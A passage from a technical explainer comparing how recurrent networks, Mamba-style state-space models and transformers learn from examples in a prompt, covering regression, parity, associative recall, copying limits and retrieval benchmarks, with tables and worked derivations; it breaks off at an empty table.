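Lee and colleagues tested this with problems that differ in every prompt. They trained thirteen architectures, with up to about 530,000 parameters each, on associative recall, linear regression and classification. The architectures included three recurrent networks (a simple one, an LSTM and a GRU, which is a gated network similar to an LSTM), two convolutional networks, two transformers, and several newer designs. The newer designs included Mamba, RetNet (linear attention with a fixed rate of decay) and RWKV (another recurrent relative of linear attention). They ran every architecture at least 27 times for each task and difficulty, covering three learning rates, three depths and three random seeds.

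All thirteen architectures learned the easiest version of all three tasks. On regression with five input variables, the best LSTM and GRU runs had an error of 0.00 after 31 examples, the same as the transformers. The architectures' results differed more on harder versions. The next table gives the mean squared error on regression with 20 variables, where always answering zero would give an error of about 20.

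| Architecture | Best run, 31 examples | Average run, 31 examples | Best run, 1,023 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 8.08 | 15.94 | 6.17 |
| LSTM | 4.39 | 13.79 | 9.80 |
| GRU | 4.94 | 13.52 | 6.78 |
| S4 | 5.23 | 10.12 | 90.50 |
| RWKV | 2.44 | 4.37 | 6.94 |
| Mamba | 0.03 | 2.55 | 41.25 |
| RetNet | 0.02 | 1.13 | 1.77 |
| Transformer (Llama 2 design) | 0.01 | 0.42 | 20.40 |

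With 31 examples, the best Mamba and RetNet runs were practically as good as the transformer. Averaged over all runs, the transformer did better, especially against the older recurrent networks, whose good scores came from a few lucky combinations of settings. These averages partly depend on how well the settings tried suited each architecture, and recurrent models can be sensitive to the learning rate. Still, someone who could do only a few runs would have had far better odds of a good result with the transformer.

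Results on the other tasks were similar. On the hardest recall task, Mamba, RetNet and the transformer with the Llama 2 design each averaged 80% with 31 examples, while the LSTM averaged 16% and the GRU 24%. The 80% was probably a ceiling, because the examples were drawn at random and a model can't look up a key that hasn't appeared yet. With 63 examples, Mamba's average rose to 96%. On classification with eight classes, Mamba's best run reached 70% with 255 examples, the highest accuracy of any architecture.

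That last result is unusual, because most models got worse on prompts much longer than those in training, and no architecture kept improving on every task. With 1,023 examples (the last column of the table), Mamba's predictions were worse than always answering zero, and the transformer's were no better than that. RetNet held up best. Lee and colleagues suspect that RetNet and RWKV give more weight to recent context. If so, they were stable because they partly ignored the extra examples. The LSTM's and GRU's errors fell to 2.25 and 1.61 with 127 examples, then rose.

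Some of the transformers' decline came from the way they encode position. One of the two designs learns a separate vector for every position in the prompt, so training never adjusted the vectors for positions beyond the training length. When Lee and colleagues removed positional information, the best transformer stayed nearly perfect on recall at every length, and it still declined on regression, though less.

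They also repeated Chan and colleagues' image experiment with all thirteen architectures. On average, the recurrent networks again tended to memorise. But in the best runs, in-context learning emerged in every architecture except one of the convolutional networks, and it emerged in the GRU even when only half of the training sequences repeated the query's class. Lee and colleagues attribute the recurrent networks' success to a lucky choice of settings. That success refutes the idea that recurrent networks can't learn this task, but its dependence on luck supports Chan and colleagues' broader point that they rarely do so when they can memorise instead. RetNet, one of the strongest performers on the other tasks, also learned to use the examples in only 2 of 108 runs, so an architecture can evidently be good at learning from examples without being likely to acquire that skill.

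### Where Mamba matches transformers and where it doesn't

Mamba was the strongest of the new recurrent designs in early 2024, and two groups compared it with transformers in more detail. *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2024) compared the models at roughly equal parameter counts and equal training computation.

| Task | Mamba compared with the transformer |
|---|---|
| Linear regression, full or with 3 of 20 variables active | About equal |
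| Imitating a random two-layer neural network | About equal |
| Imitating a random decision tree | Worse |
| Regression with varied false examples mixed in | Worse |
| Regression with one false example repeated many times | Better |
| Sparse parity | Much better |
| Recalling random vectors by key | Much worse |

The results on the two kinds of false example suggest that the models filter their input differently. In one task, 90% of the examples were the same meaningless vector, and Mamba learned to ignore it better than the transformer did. The transformer did better in the other task, where half of the examples were misleading and no two of those were alike, so a model had to detect them by comparing them with the other examples.

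The most surprising result is for sparse parity. Each input is a list of ten numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the numbers in two positions, which the model has to identify from the examples. If they are the second and fifth, an input with −1 in both places has the answer 1. There are only 45 possible pairs, and each example rules out about half of those that remain, so six or seven examples usually contain enough information. The prompts had 140 examples, but transformers did no better than guessing, even with 24 layers and a million training steps, while a two-layer Mamba solved the task.

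Park and colleagues say transformers "cannot perform" parity, but they showed only that training failed at the sizes they tried. When they replaced a transformer's positional encoding with an initial Mamba block, it learned parity almost as quickly as Mamba. They think the block's convolution may be what helps. A version of Mamba whose state update doesn't depend on the input also solved parity, so the input-dependent gates can't be the explanation.

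Mamba did worse than transformers at recall, however, because its fixed-size state can hold only a limited number of separate items. When given 32 pairs of random vectors, it had a mean squared error above 0.1 in every configuration. In one configuration, its error was 0.15, compared with 0.0000002 for a transformer.

Park and colleagues built MambaFormer in response. It replaces the transformer's feed-forward layers with Mamba blocks, keeps the attention layers, and starts with a Mamba block instead of a positional encoding. It learned parity as fast as Mamba and came close to the transformer on recall, with an error of 0.0000004. On the other regression tasks, it did about as well as the better of Mamba and the transformer. A hybrid without the initial Mamba block also learned parity, but needed much more training.

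MambaFormer was less impressive on Xie and colleagues' hidden-Markov text, scoring 79.6% against 84.2% for a transformer and 87.1% for Mamba, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The LSTM again beat all three, scoring 96.4% with about a third as many parameters. Another group has therefore reproduced Xie and colleagues' result, even against much newer architectures.

Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) reached similar conclusions in *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?*, using models of about 10 million parameters with three training runs each. On linear regression, Mamba and the transformer both closely matched least squares for up to 40 examples, the most they had seen in training. With more than 40, all three Mamba runs got much worse, while two of the three transformers barely declined. On decision trees, two of the three transformers did substantially better than Mamba, which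 agrees with Park and colleagues' results. These transformers had no positional encoding, so the comparison is fairer to attention than Lee and colleagues' main experiment was.

The two groups disagree about why S4, Mamba's predecessor, does so much worse at regression. Grazzi and colleagues suspect its fixed update, which treats every token the same way. Park and colleagues tested this by replacing Mamba's update with S4's. On linear regression, the hybrid performed much more like Mamba than like S4, so most of the improvement must have come from other parts of the architecture, such as the gating. Mamba's input-dependent update made a bigger difference on decision trees and neural networks. Architectures often differ in several parts at once, so the part an architecture is named after may not be responsible for its results.

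Grazzi and colleagues also measured how accurate their models' answers were after each layer. They passed each layer's internal vectors through the model's final output step and corrected the result with a single scale and shift. On linear regression, the error fell by a roughly constant factor from layer to layer in both architectures, which is consistent with each layer improving on the previous layer's answer. Both ended up more accurate than 24 steps of ordinary gradient descent. When Mamba received 160 examples, its middle layers found a good answer and the later layers made it worse. At least some of its failure on long prompts therefore occurs after it has extracted the information.

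### Learning a new language from a few strings

Transformers had a much clearer lead on RegBench, where a model infers the rules of a random automaton from 10 to 20 strings. Akyürek and colleagues trained ten architectures on between 150 and 40,000 automata, and transformers beat all the others across a range of training-set sizes. Most of the other models did worse than a method that simply counts short sequences in the prompt, unless they had a great deal of training data. There was no such gap on associative recall, which every architecture except S4 had learned with 5,000 training examples.

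Park and colleagues later trained some of the same architectures for longer. This table shows how often the models predicted a symbol that the automaton allowed.

| Model | 15 passes through the data | 120 passes |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 51.0% | 73.5% |
| Mamba | 69.4% | 87.8% |
| Transformer | 92.6% | 98.9% |
| MambaFormer | 99.8% | 99.8% |

With longer training, Mamba's gap to the transformer shrank from 23 points to 11, so part of the original gap arose because Mamba learns more slowly. The remaining 11 points could be a real limit or could shrink with further training. MambaFormer was nearly perfect after the shorter training run.

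The LSTM does poorly here but did well on hidden-Markov text, even though the two kinds of text are mathematically close. The difference is that Xie and colleagues used the same five concepts in training and testing, whereas every RegBench test uses a new automaton. An LSTM can store five known concepts in its weights and use its state only to track which one fits. On RegBench, it has to collect the statistics of the new language in its state.

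Akyürek and colleagues traced how transformers collect those statistics. In an eight-layer model with one attention head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 each attended to the previous token, and together they gave every position a record of the two symbols before it. The head in layer 5, the n-gram head mentioned earlier, then attended to the symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the latest two symbols. After "n h", for instance, it attended to every symbol that had previously followed "n h".

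The transformers didn't seem to reconstruct the automaton. Akyürek and colleagues compared a large transformer's predictions with the true probabilities and with the predictions of other methods, measuring distance on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The transformer was closest, at 0.16, to a small network that received only the frequencies of short sequences and learned how to weight them. Its distance was 0.21 to a method that counts three-symbol sequences, 0.31 to an algorithm that tries to infer the automaton, and 0.36 to the true probabilities. Akyürek and colleagues were also better able to read such frequencies from the internal vectors of transformers than from those of any other architecture, particularly for sequences of two and three symbols.

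They then built n-gram heads into recurrent and convolutional models, with a fixed rule for which tokens to attend to, and those models also improved on RegBench. This supports the idea that the models had lacked a way to count sequences. It doesn't show that a fixed-size state can do the counting, because the added head looks up matches in a record of the prompt, and that record grows as new sequences appear, even if it is compressed.

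### What the state has to hold

Many of these results make more sense if one asks how much information about the examples a model has to keep. For linear regression the answer is surprisingly little. A model can update two running totals with each example:

$$A_t = A_{t-1} + x_t x_t^\top, \qquad b_t = b_{t-1} + y_t x_t .$$

The least-squares solution is $w = A_t^{-1} b_t$ as soon as $A_t$ is invertible. Take the examples (1, 0) → 2, (0, 1) → −1 and (1, 1) → 1. The totals are

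$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and solving for the weights gives $w = (2, -1)$, which fits all three. The individual examples are no longer needed. With 20 input variables, the totals contain 230 distinct numbers, whether the prompt has 40 examples or 40,000. A fixed-size memory is therefore no obstacle to regression in principle. Recalling random vectors is different because no total can stand in for the separate items.

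That a compact summary exists doesn't mean training will find it. Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *From Markov to Laplace*, studied a case in which it does. They trained models on random Markov chains, in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the latest symbol or the latest few. Each sequence came from a new chain. The best predictor for this problem is a form of Laplace smoothing, which adds a small constant to every count:

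$$P(\text{next} = j \mid \text{current} = i) = \frac{n_{ij} + \beta}{\sum_{k} n_{ik} + m\beta} .$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of times $j$ has followed $i$ so far, and $m$ is the number of different symbols. If every set of transition probabilities is equally likely in advance, the right constant is $\beta = 1$.

Suppose the sequence so far is "a b b a b b b a b". The counts are as follows.

| Current symbol | Followed by a | Followed by b | Probability of a next | Probability of b next |
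|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 3 | (0 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.20 | (3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.80 |
| b | 2 | 3 | (2 + 1) / (5 + 2) ≈ 0.43 | (3 + 1) / (5 + 2) ≈ 0.57 |

The latest symbol is "b", so the prediction comes from the second row. The first row shows why the constant matters. There, "a" has not yet followed "a", but three observations are too few to rule it out. A model that gave it zero probability would have infinite loss the first time it happened. The formula is the same as in the earlier coin example, with a separate coin for each current symbol.

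Bondaschi and colleagues found that a Mamba with a single layer learns this estimator, which a one-layer transformer does not. Their analysis gives the credit to Mamba's short convolution. The reason is easiest to see in the notation of linear attention. Let $e_x$ be a vector with a 1 in the place for symbol $x$ and zeros elsewhere. If the convolution makes the previous symbol available as a key and the current one as a value, the state update

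$$S_t = S_{t-1} + e_{x_t} e_{x_{t-1}}^\top$$

adds 1 to the count for the latest transition. Multiplying the state by $e_{x_t}$ then returns the counts for everything that has followed the current symbol. The convolution thus does the joining that takes a transformer an extra layer.

The count table needs much more memory as the number of symbols grows. Two symbols need four counts. RegBench has 18 symbols, so its pairs need 324 counts and its three-symbol sequences need 5,832. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a full table of pairs would have 2.5 billion entries, far more than a recurrent state can hold. Most pairs never occur in any one text, and a model could store the others approximately, but it can't simply scale up the exact solution.

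Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression* that training leads Mamba to a variant of online gradient descent, with an error bound comparable to a transformer's. Online gradient descent uses each example once, as it arrives, and then discards it. The standard version is the delta rule described earlier, with the input as the key, its target as the value and the step size as $\beta_t$. A transformer can instead use all the stored examples at every layer, and researchers usually describe its method as gradient descent on the whole set.

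In a single pass, fitting a later example can undo the fit to an earlier one. Suppose the true weights are (2, −1), the step size is 1, and the examples are (1, 0) → 2 and (0.6, 0.8) → 0.4. The first example changes the weights from (0, 0) to (2, 0). These predict 1.2 for the second example, which is 0.8 too high, so the update changes them to (1.52, −0.64). They now fit the second example but no longer fit the first. Least squares would recover (2, −1) exactly. One pass of this kind therefore can't explain how the deeper Mamba models in Grazzi and colleagues' experiments came so close to least squares with 40 examples. Their layer-by-layer measurements suggest that later layers refine the first estimate, but no one has shown that each layer performs another pass of the same algorithm.

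### From trained learners to language models

Attention is not necessary for in-context learning. Small recurrent and state-space models can learn regression, classification, parity and simple Markov chains from a prompt, and the best of them match or beat transformers of similar size on several of these tasks. But apart from the networks trained on hidden-Markov text and the image labels, these models had trained on the same kind of problem they were tested on. Language models are not trained this way, and Chan and colleagues' experiment suggests that architectures may differ most when training doesn't require in-context learning.

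In a small attempt to bridge the gap, Lee and colleagues trained the thirteen architectures, at about 33 million parameters each, on simple children's stories. The transformers and Mamba gained the most from having more text before the token they were predicting. They then gave the models prompts made of sentence pairs in which something happens to a girl called Lilly and she is then "happy" or "sad". More examples raised accuracy at first, but the gains soon stopped, and Lee and colleagues think the models had only learned that the answer should be one of those two words. When the two words were swapped in the examples, most architectures, including the transformers, failed to follow the swap. Hyena was the main exception. Models this small are probably a poor guide to larger ones, since the ability to follow swapped labels tends to grow with scale.

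Grazzi and colleagues tested larger, pretrained models. Their 27 tasks included translating words, forming plurals and naming capitals, with five examples in each prompt. The 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba performed about as well as GPT-J, a transformer with 6 billion parameters, and close to a 7-billion-parameter Llama. It also beat an RWKV model of similar size. So a recurrent language model can use examples. The comparison is weaker evidence of how well it learns from them, because a model can name the capital of Peru only if it learned it in pretraining, and the Llama model was trained on different data.

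A good score on ordinary text prediction doesn't settle whether a model can learn a task from examples. In Xie and colleagues' experiment with 50 tokens, the LSTM predicted held-out text slightly worse than the 16-layer transformer, with a loss of 1.35 against 1.33, but it completed 95.8% of the prompts correctly, compared with 84.7% for the transformer.

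## Why is exact lookup in the context harder for a fixed-size memory?

Running totals are enough for regression, but exact lookup has no equivalent summary. A fixed-size memory can therefore fail at lookup either because its state has too few bits to hold the text or because it stores the items in a way that mixes them up, even with plenty of bits. The limit on bits is easy to prove but rarely matters at the lengths where recurrent models start to fail.

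### Counting the strings that a state can tell apart

Suppose a recurrent model reads $n$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$ and then has to write them out again. There are $V^n$ possible strings. After reading, the model has only its state to work from, so two strings that lead to the same state also lead to the same output, and at least one of the two copies is wrong. Copying every string therefore takes at least $V^n$ different states. A state of $b$ bits can take $2^b$ values, which gives

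$$2^b \ge V^n \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad b \ge n \log_2 V .$$

A 14-bit state has 16,384 possible values, but there are 17,576 strings of three letters, so a model with that state must get at least 1,192 of the strings wrong, however well it is trained.

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves the corresponding limit on accuracy. If every string of $n$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$ is equally likely, a model with a $b$-bit state can copy at most a share $2^b / V^n$ of them with every token right. A model whose state is ten bits too small therefore succeeds on at most one string in 1,024. The limit holds for any number of weights and any amount of computation per token, so enlarging the network without enlarging its state doesn't raise it. Ordinary text needs fewer bits because it is more predictable than random tokens.

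The same paper constructs a two-layer transformer that copies long random strings. Like the n-gram heads described earlier, it finds the last few tokens it wrote in the original string and copies the token that follows them. This fails only if that run of tokens appears more than once in the original. With 300 random letters and runs of five, the chance of a repeat is below 0.8%, and each extra letter in the run divides that bound by 26. The transformer's width therefore only has to grow with the logarithm of the string's length. A transformer that Jelassi and colleagues trained on copying seems to have learned a similar method, since its accuracy began to drop when they inserted duplicate runs of five or more tokens.

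The counting argument also applies to transformers. A transformer's cache grows in proportion to the length of the string, and Jelassi and colleagues point out that this is close to the minimum memory copying requires.

### One-token answers need just as much memory

Answering a question with a single token takes as much memory as copying the whole text if the question comes after the text and could be about any symbol in it. For example, there are 16 possible texts of four binary symbols, but a three-bit state has only eight values, so at least two texts must share a state. Suppose 0110 and 0100 do. If the question asks for the third symbol, the model gives the same answer for both texts and is wrong about one of them. To answer every possible question correctly, the model needs a different state for every text.

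In *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024) apply this kind of argument to four tasks: naming the token at a given position, associative recall, n-gram retrieval, and deciding whether a token occurs more than a given number of times. A recurrent model whose memory grows more slowly than the text fails at all four once the text is long enough. A transformer of constant size can solve them at any length if its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the length. "Solve" here means giving the right answer for every possible input, a stricter standard than a high average score.

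Letting the model write out intermediate steps doesn't remove the limit, because the model computes those steps from its state and so can't use them to recover information the state has lost. However, Wen and colleagues prove that written steps make recurrent models more powerful on other problems.

Some problems need lookup without appearing to, such as deciding whether a graph, given as a list of connections, is a tree (a network with exactly one path between any two points). Wen and colleagues prove that the same memory limit applies to this problem. They also trained Mamba and transformer models with up to 2 million parameters on graphs of 16, 32 and 64 points. When the models wrote out their steps, Mamba's accuracy fell quickly as the graphs grew. When the models could run searches over the input, all of them were almost perfect, which suggests that Mamba had trouble finding the connections,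 not reasoning about them.

Both theorems allow recurrent models to retrieve some information. Wen and colleagues note that the longest text from which such a model can retrieve reliably is proportional to the size of its state.

### The bound is far away at short lengths

Real states are large. Consider one with 524,288 numbers of 16 bits each, such as 4,096 channels with 128 numbers per channel.

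| What the model has to store | Bits |
|---|---|
| 300 random letters | 1,410 |
| 70 ten-digit phone numbers | 2,325 |
| 500 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 | 7,805 |
| Capacity of the state | 8,388,608 |

The recurrent models that Allen-Zhu trained failed to retrieve facts reliably from contexts of 500 tokens. The counting bound can't explain this, because the state could hold more than a thousand times that many tokens. The bound would rule out perfect copying only beyond about 537,000 tokens.

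Jelassi and colleagues found the same gap between capacity and performance. They compared pretrained Mamba models with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text collection with the same tokenizer. The Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting text. But when the prompt contained a phone book with 70 or more entries, the smallest transformer, with 410 million parameters, found the right number more often than the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion. It was also much better at copying passages of web text, even though the larger Mamba models had enough bits of memory to store the passages.

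Shuffling the words of a passage, which makes it harder to compress, lowered copying accuracy for both transformers and Mamba, but more for Mamba. The largest Mamba model copied no shuffled 300-token passage correctly. This suggests that memory was the problem. Even without compression, 300 tokens contain fewer than 5,000 bits, far less than the raw capacity of Mamba's state, so the state's usable capacity must have been much smaller.

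Jelassi and colleagues also trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 letters. Mamba learned the task but needed about 100 times as many training examples as the transformers. When they trained on strings of up to 50 letters, every model eventually copied strings of those lengths perfectly, but Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer. Poor tuning may account for some failures of this kind. Another part of the explanation is how these models write to memory.

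### Keys that overlap

Unlike in the earlier example with three pairs, interference can occur even when an exact solution exists. Take two pairs:

$$k_1 = (1, 0),\ v_1 = 3; \qquad k_2 = (0.6, 0.8),\ v_2 = 5.$$

The state $(3, 4)$ would return both values correctly. Linear attention instead adds up $3 \times (1, 0)$ and $5 \times (0.6, 0.8)$ and gets $(6, 4)$. A query with $k_1$ now returns 6, which is the correct 3 plus 60% of the other value, because the dot product of the keys is 0.6. For keys of length one, the general formula is

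$$S k_j = v_j + \sum_{i \ne j} (k_i^\top k_j)\, v_i .$$

The sum on the right is the interference. It disappears only if the overlaps are zero or happen to cancel out.

| Memory | Result for $k_1$ (correct: 3) | Result for $k_2$ (correct: 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 6 | 6.8 |
| Linear attention with squared dot products | 4.8 | 6.08 |
| Delta rule, one pass | 4.92 | 5 |
| Delta rule, two passes | 3.69 | 5 |

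Storing the numbers with more decimal places would change nothing in this table. A single number could already hold both values, written side by side as 35, but a linear memory reads by taking a dot product with the query, and no dot product separates the 3 from the 5.

As before, the delta rule's second write disturbs the first value. A second pass over the same two pairs cuts the remaining error from 1.92 to 0.69. A second pass doesn't help linear attention, because it only doubles every number in the state.

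Interference grows with the number of stored pairs. In $d$ dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in magnitude. If the values are of similar size and random sign, the interference from $n-1$ other pairs is about $\sqrt{(n-1)/d}$ times as large as a stored value. With 64-dimensional keys, the interference is a quarter as large as the correct value for 5 pairs, half as large for 17, and equally large for 65. A trained model can learn better keys than random ones, and it can tolerate some error because its answer is correct as long as the right token scores highest. The limit still depends on the number of dimensions available for keys rather than the total number of bits.

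The second row of the table shows one way to get more dimensions without more weights. Replacing each key $(x, y)$ with $(x^2, \sqrt{2}\,xy, y^2)$ squares every dot product, so an overlap of 0.6 becomes 0.36, while the overlap of a key with itself stays at 1. However, the state must then hold three numbers instead of two.

A model can fail at lookup even when its state has enough capacity. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, Boesch and Wee (2026) trained small delta-rule models that could recall values from 32 pairs. The models fell to chance with only 4 pairs when a long run of distracting tokens separated the pairs from the query. When they trained the same architecture with a gradually growing distance between the pairs and the query, accuracy rose from 2.1% to 100%. The method worked for 7 of 10 random seeds. The models are tiny, but the result rules out lack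 of capacity as the reason for this particular failure.

### Recall improves as the state grows

*Zoology*, by Arora and colleagues, traced most of the gap on real text to repeated word pairs. On those tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41, against 3.43 for a Hyena model 20 times as large. In the multi-query recall task, two-layer attention models with a width of 64 had perfect scores at every length up to 512 tokens, while gated-convolution models scored above 90% only when their width was at least equal to the sequence length.

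That result probably has more to do with the filters in these convolution models than with overlapping keys. The filters are fixed after training, so a model that has to look back 9 tokens for one query and 10 for the next needs a separate mechanism for each distance. Mamba is less restricted because its update depends on the input. With a finer search over learning rates, Okpekpe and Orvieto got it to solve the task at lengths well above its width.

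Arora and colleagues checked their diagnosis by adding attention to three layers of a 360-million-parameter convolution model, but only at tokens that had already occurred in the text. This closed 85% of the gap to a transformer on the repeated pairs. Adding attention at randomly chosen tokens closed none of it, so the convolution model was missing lookup in particular, not just extra computation.

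Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) then varied the state size directly in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*. They trained six kinds of model on multi-query recall with up to 64 pairs and tested them with up to 256. Within each kind, a larger state almost always improved recall. Recall still differed between kinds at the same state size, and Mamba had the best recall for its state size among the existing recurrent and convolutional designs.

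Their own design, called Based, combines two types of attention. Ordinary softmax attention covers only the last 64 tokens or so and handles precise local comparisons. Linear attention covers everything else, with keys expanded so that the dot product $q^\top k$ becomes

$$1 + q^\top k + \tfrac{1}{2}(q^\top k)^2 ,$$

which approximates the exponential in softmax. The squared term works as in the example above. Keys of 16 dimensions turn into 153 features, and the state grows to match. The next table compares models of about 1.3 billion parameters that all read the same 10 billion tokens in the same order.

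| Test | Transformer | Based | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on all text (lower is better) | 7.26 | 7.43 | 7.48 |
| Common-sense questions | 47.6 | 46.7 | 46.8 |
| SWDE (finding facts in web pages) | 42.0 | 30.8 | 25.9 |
| FDA (finding facts in documents) | 73.2 | 24.4 | 12.9 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 36.2 | 30.5 | 28.2 |

The models perform almost equally on the first two rows but differ widely where the answer has to come from the prompt. Based does better than Mamba on all three retrieval tests but remains well behind the transformer, especially on FDA. Recall also depends less consistently on state size with real documents than on the artificial task. When Arora and colleagues increased the key size in smaller Based models from 8 to 16, 24 and 32, perplexity on repeated pairs improved at every step, but FDA accuracy went from 12.8% to 11.7%, 20.9% and 12.9%.

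Weak recall may affect few-shot learning too. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the 360-million-parameter transformer's average score rose from 46.3 with no demonstrations to 48.9 with five. Based's average rose from 45.7 to 48.0, while Mamba's fell from 46.6 to 45.2. This is only weak evidence, because the differences are small and scores on several of the tasks were close to chance.

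The length of the text matters a great deal. *Just read twice* (Arora, Timalsina and colleagues, 2024), by the same group, tested models with 1.3 billion parameters, this time trained on 50 billion tokens, on FDA documents cut to different lengths.

| Model | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | About 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.6% | 83.5% | 79.7% |
| Based | 69.3% | 58.8% | 36.1% |
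| Mamba | 55.4% | 40.1% | 21.0% |

The transformer's score drops 6 points from the shortest to the longest version, and Mamba's drops 34. A comparison at a single length could therefore make the gap look moderate or very large, depending on the length chosen.

### Which parts of learning from examples need lookup?

Recall tests isolate lookup, but learning from demonstrations also involves combining evidence, where a fixed memory does well. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, built a regression problem that separates these demands. Each response follows the rule

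$$y_s = x_{\rho(s)}^\top \theta + \varepsilon_s ,$$

where $\theta$ is a hidden vector of weights, new for every sequence, and $\varepsilon_s$ is noise. The function $\rho$ specifies which input produced the response. In ordinary regression it is the input at the same step, so $\rho(s) = s$, but it can also be an earlier one. At every step the model predicts the next response. Its score is its cumulative regret, which here means its total squared error in excess of the Bayes predictor's.

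The Bayes predictor performs three steps. It pairs each response with the input that produced it (evidence assembly, in the paper's terms). It combines the pairs into a running estimate of $\theta$ (belief maintenance). Then it finds the input that produces the next response and applies the estimate to it (addressing). Arda and colleagues make each step the bottleneck in turn.

With $\rho(s) = s$, the pairs are already given, so the only difficulty is combining them into an estimate. The analysis starts with the simplest version of each family, a single layer of linear attention and a single state-space layer with a fixed update. Both can weight an example only by its age. Attention weights every example in a window equally, while the state-space layer's weights decay exponentially with age.

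Neither scheme is ideal, because the right weight depends on how many examples have arrived. If attention uses a window of 1,000 steps, each example gets about a thousandth of the total weight, so after ten examples the estimate is only about 1% of its proper size. A short window avoids this slow start but makes later estimates noisy. The best window grows with the square root of the sequence length $T$. Exponential fading balances these two errors better, and Arda and colleagues prove that no weighting by age has lower regret. To leading order, attention's regret is at least $2/\sqrt{3}$ times as large, or about 15% higher.

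This advantage is specific to the stripped-down layers, since normalisation or extra depth lets both families adapt their weights and beat that limit. In experiments with more realistic single-layer models, a LLaMA-type transformer and Mamba-2, the result depended on the task. When the best predictor weighted all past evidence equally, as it does for a rule that never changes, Mamba-2 had 1.9 times the transformer's regret. When the best weights faded exponentially, the transformer had 4.3 times Mamba-2's regret. Both gaps largely closed when each model started from weights that favoured the pattern it had handled worse, so both architectures can learn either pattern, but each learns one more easily. Few-shot prompting seems closer to the first case, which favours the transformer, because demonstrations of a fixed task are usually all equally relevant.

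In the second case, each response belongs to the input $K$ steps earlier, as when a reward arrives after a delay. A one-layer linear attention model now fails at any width, and its regret grows in proportion to the sequence length. A one-layer state-space model also fails this way if its short convolution covers $K$ steps or fewer. Two layers of attention solve the problem, and so does a single state-space layer whose convolution spans $K+1$ steps.

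The state-space model needs less memory than attention to achieve the same rate of regret. It stores the last $K$ vectors for the pairing and keeps its estimate in a fixed-size state. Attention uses its window for both the pairing and the estimate, and the window has to grow with $\sqrt{T}$ even if the delay is short.

Arda and colleagues tested this on a harder problem with 30 options, in which a model had to predict rewards that arrived 16 steps late. They scored models from 0, for ignoring the history, to 1, for matching the Bayes predictor. Two-layer models of both kinds improved only once the attention window or the convolution reached 17 steps. The smallest transformer to score above 0.8 used 5.2 times as much memory as the smallest Mamba-2 to do so. However, the convolution in a standard Mamba-2 spans only four tokens, and in this experiment adding a second layer did not make up for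 a short convolution. Mamba-2's memory advantage therefore applies to standard models only at very short distances. That may be enough for many few-shot prompts, in which a short label directly follows its input.

**Looking up by content.** In the third case, every input carries one of $R$ keys, and each response belongs to the most recent earlier input with the same key. The keys arrive in shuffled rounds, such as a, c, b and then b, a, c for three keys. The fourth response then belongs to the third input, the fifth to the first and the sixth to the second, so a model can't find the right input by looking back a fixed distance.

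Interference harms the prediction much more than the estimate of $\theta$. If a model mistakenly pairs a response with some unrelated inputs, the errors are random and average out over many examples, so its estimate can still be good. But the prediction depends on one particular input, and if the model retrieves a blend of several inputs, that error doesn't average out. This would also explain why Mamba did so much better at regression than at vector recall in the experiments by Park and colleagues.

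Linear attention of any fixed depth fails on this task no matter how wide it is, and so do fixed-depth state-space models whose gates are linear functions of the input. Softmax attention succeeds with a width that grows like $\log R$. State-space models with sigmoid gates in their first layer can also succeed, but their state must keep the candidates distinct, which requires a size of at least roughly $R/\log R$. Doubling the number of keys adds a constant to the width required for attention but almost doubles the state size required for the state-space model. Arda and colleagues report this as an exponential advantage in width. Unlike the counting bounds, their result sets a minimum for how many numbers the state contains, and it holds even if each number has unlimited precision.

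The experiments agree qualitatively with the theory. With 32 keys, a transformer without softmax and a Mamba-2 with a fixed update both stayed far below the Bayes predictor, while the full versions did much better. Arda and colleagues then varied the number of keys from 8 to 128 and looked for the smallest width that scored 0.8. This width stayed between 10 and 24 for the transformer, but rose steeply for Mamba-2 until no width they tried was enough. They kept the best run from a sweep of seeds and learning rates each time, so bad luck in training is a less likely explanation.

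### Asking the question first

All these limits assume that the question comes last, since a model that already knows the question can discard whatever doesn't match.

Jelassi and colleagues trained models on n-gram retrieval with strings of up to 30 tokens, then tested them on longer ones. With the query at the end, Mamba and the LSTM did poorly beyond the training length, while the transformers still did well. When the query was moved to the start, the recurrent models were perfect at every length tested and beat two of the transformer variants.

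*Just read twice* analyses the effect using two sets of tokens, A and B, given one after the other. The model has to find what they have in common:

> 7 11 17 16 4 6 9 * 8 1 5 6 → 6

A recurrent model comparing set A with a later set B has to remember all of A until B arrives, so the size of A determines how much memory it needs. If A is a document with 1,000 facts and B is a single question, the model needs much more memory than if the question came first. Repeating the whole input removes this dependence on order, and nobody has to know in advance which set is smaller. The model can store the smaller set when it first sees it, then compare the larger set against it while reading. Arora and colleagues prove that the memory required then depends on the size of the smaller set.

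They applied this to existing language models by giving the document and the question twice before asking for an answer. They report an average gain of 11.0 points on six retrieval tasks, for what they describe as 16 recurrent models. Their results in fact list 14 recurrent models and two transformers, and the figure matches the average over all 16. The recurrent models alone gained 11.3 points and the transformers 9.3. These are the averages for the models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 50 billion tokens:

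| Model | Prompt given once | Prompt given twice |
|---|---|---|
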